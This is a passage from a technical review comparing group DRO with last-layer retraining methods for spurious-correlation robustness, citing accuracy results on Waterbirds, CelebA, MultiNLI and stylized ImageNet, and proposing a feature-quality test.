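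They report that average accuracy was nearly the same for last-layer retraining and ERM, and hardly changed with the group ratio. The DFR results are less encouraging, with drops of 4 to 5 points on three of the same datasets. A developer should therefore measure the drop rather than assume it will be small.

### Whether reweighting the whole network damages its features

The evidence mostly goes against the idea that group DRO harms performance on the original distribution by disrupting feature learning, even if features learned in natural proportions are good enough.

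*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) provides the most direct test, applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. On one dataset, worst-group accuracy was 91.1% with ERM's features and 90% with group DRO's, and the other datasets gave similar results. Retraining the last layer also added little to group DRO's own models, so group DRO had apparently learned features about as good as ERM's and already weighted them well. This result also counts against the claim in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) that group DRO does better because it learns more robust features.

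The benchmark results also give little sign that reweighting damages features. On CelebA, group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 0.6 points higher than DFR's, which is within the noise, and its average accuracy is 1.6 points higher. On MultiNLI, its worst-group accuracy is 3 points higher than DFR's and its average accuracy is 0.7 points lower. GSR matches group DRO's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI using frozen ERM features, so group DRO's advantage over DFR there probably came from its example weights. But GSR's average accuracy is then 1.6 points below group DRO's. If training the whole network on reweighted data had seriously damaged its features, group DRO should have done worse than the methods that retrain only the last layer.

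DFR wins on both measures only on Waterbirds, where it also has more examples from the rarest group. Its balanced subsets contain 133 waterbirds on land, while group DRO trains on 56. On CelebA, group DRO has more, with 1,387 blond men to DFR's 182. The number of rare examples could explain the differences in results even if the features were the same.

Models learn worse features when the original data are missing from the start. Kirichenko and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet photographs with models trained on stylized copies, which keep the shapes but replace the textures. "Shape decisions" are the percentage of images with conflicting shape and texture cues that a model classified by shape.

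| Training | Accuracy on original photographs | Shape decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, originals | 76.0% | 21.4% |
| Last layer only, stylized | 65.1% | 34.0% |
| Whole network, stylized | 60.3% | 81.4% |
| Last layer only, both | 74.5% | 30.6% |
| Whole network, both | 74.6% | 34.7% |

Retraining only the last layer, with no weight on the originals, lowered accuracy on them by 10.9 points. Retraining the whole network this way lowered it by another 4.8 points, a loss that better features would have prevented. But only the fully retrained network came to rely mainly on shape, so freezing the features also lost most of the robustness. When training included both kinds of image, freezing the features barely changed accuracy on the originals.

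Retraining the whole network with reweighted data can improve both worst-group and average accuracy over retraining only the last layer. Qiao and colleagues tested this on a simplified Colored MNIST with a network of about 5,000 parameters. With GSR's weights, retraining the whole network gave 94.1% on the worst group and 96.0% on average, compared with 91.2% and 95.4% for the last layer alone. With a crude estimate of H, however, full retraining reached only 80.2% on the worst group, slightly below ERM.

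The variance and correlation of the features can also limit how well a last layer performs. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) rescaled frozen ERM features so that they were uncorrelated and had equal variance. A linear classifier normally favors directions in which the features vary a lot, and these directions often contain misleading cues. On Waterbirds, this rescaling alone raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points without any group labels. It also helped DFR and AFR on Waterbirds, but made no significant difference to either on CelebA or MultiNLI.

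Most of these comparisons concern the worst group. A developer could test whether group DRO's features are worse for the original distribution by freezing them, refitting the last layer on held-out data with groups in their natural proportions, and comparing the average accuracy with that of an ERM model treated the same way. If the two match, the drop in average accuracy came from the last layer, but if group DRO's model is still less accurate, its features had too little training on the original data. The test takes only minutes once the features are stored.
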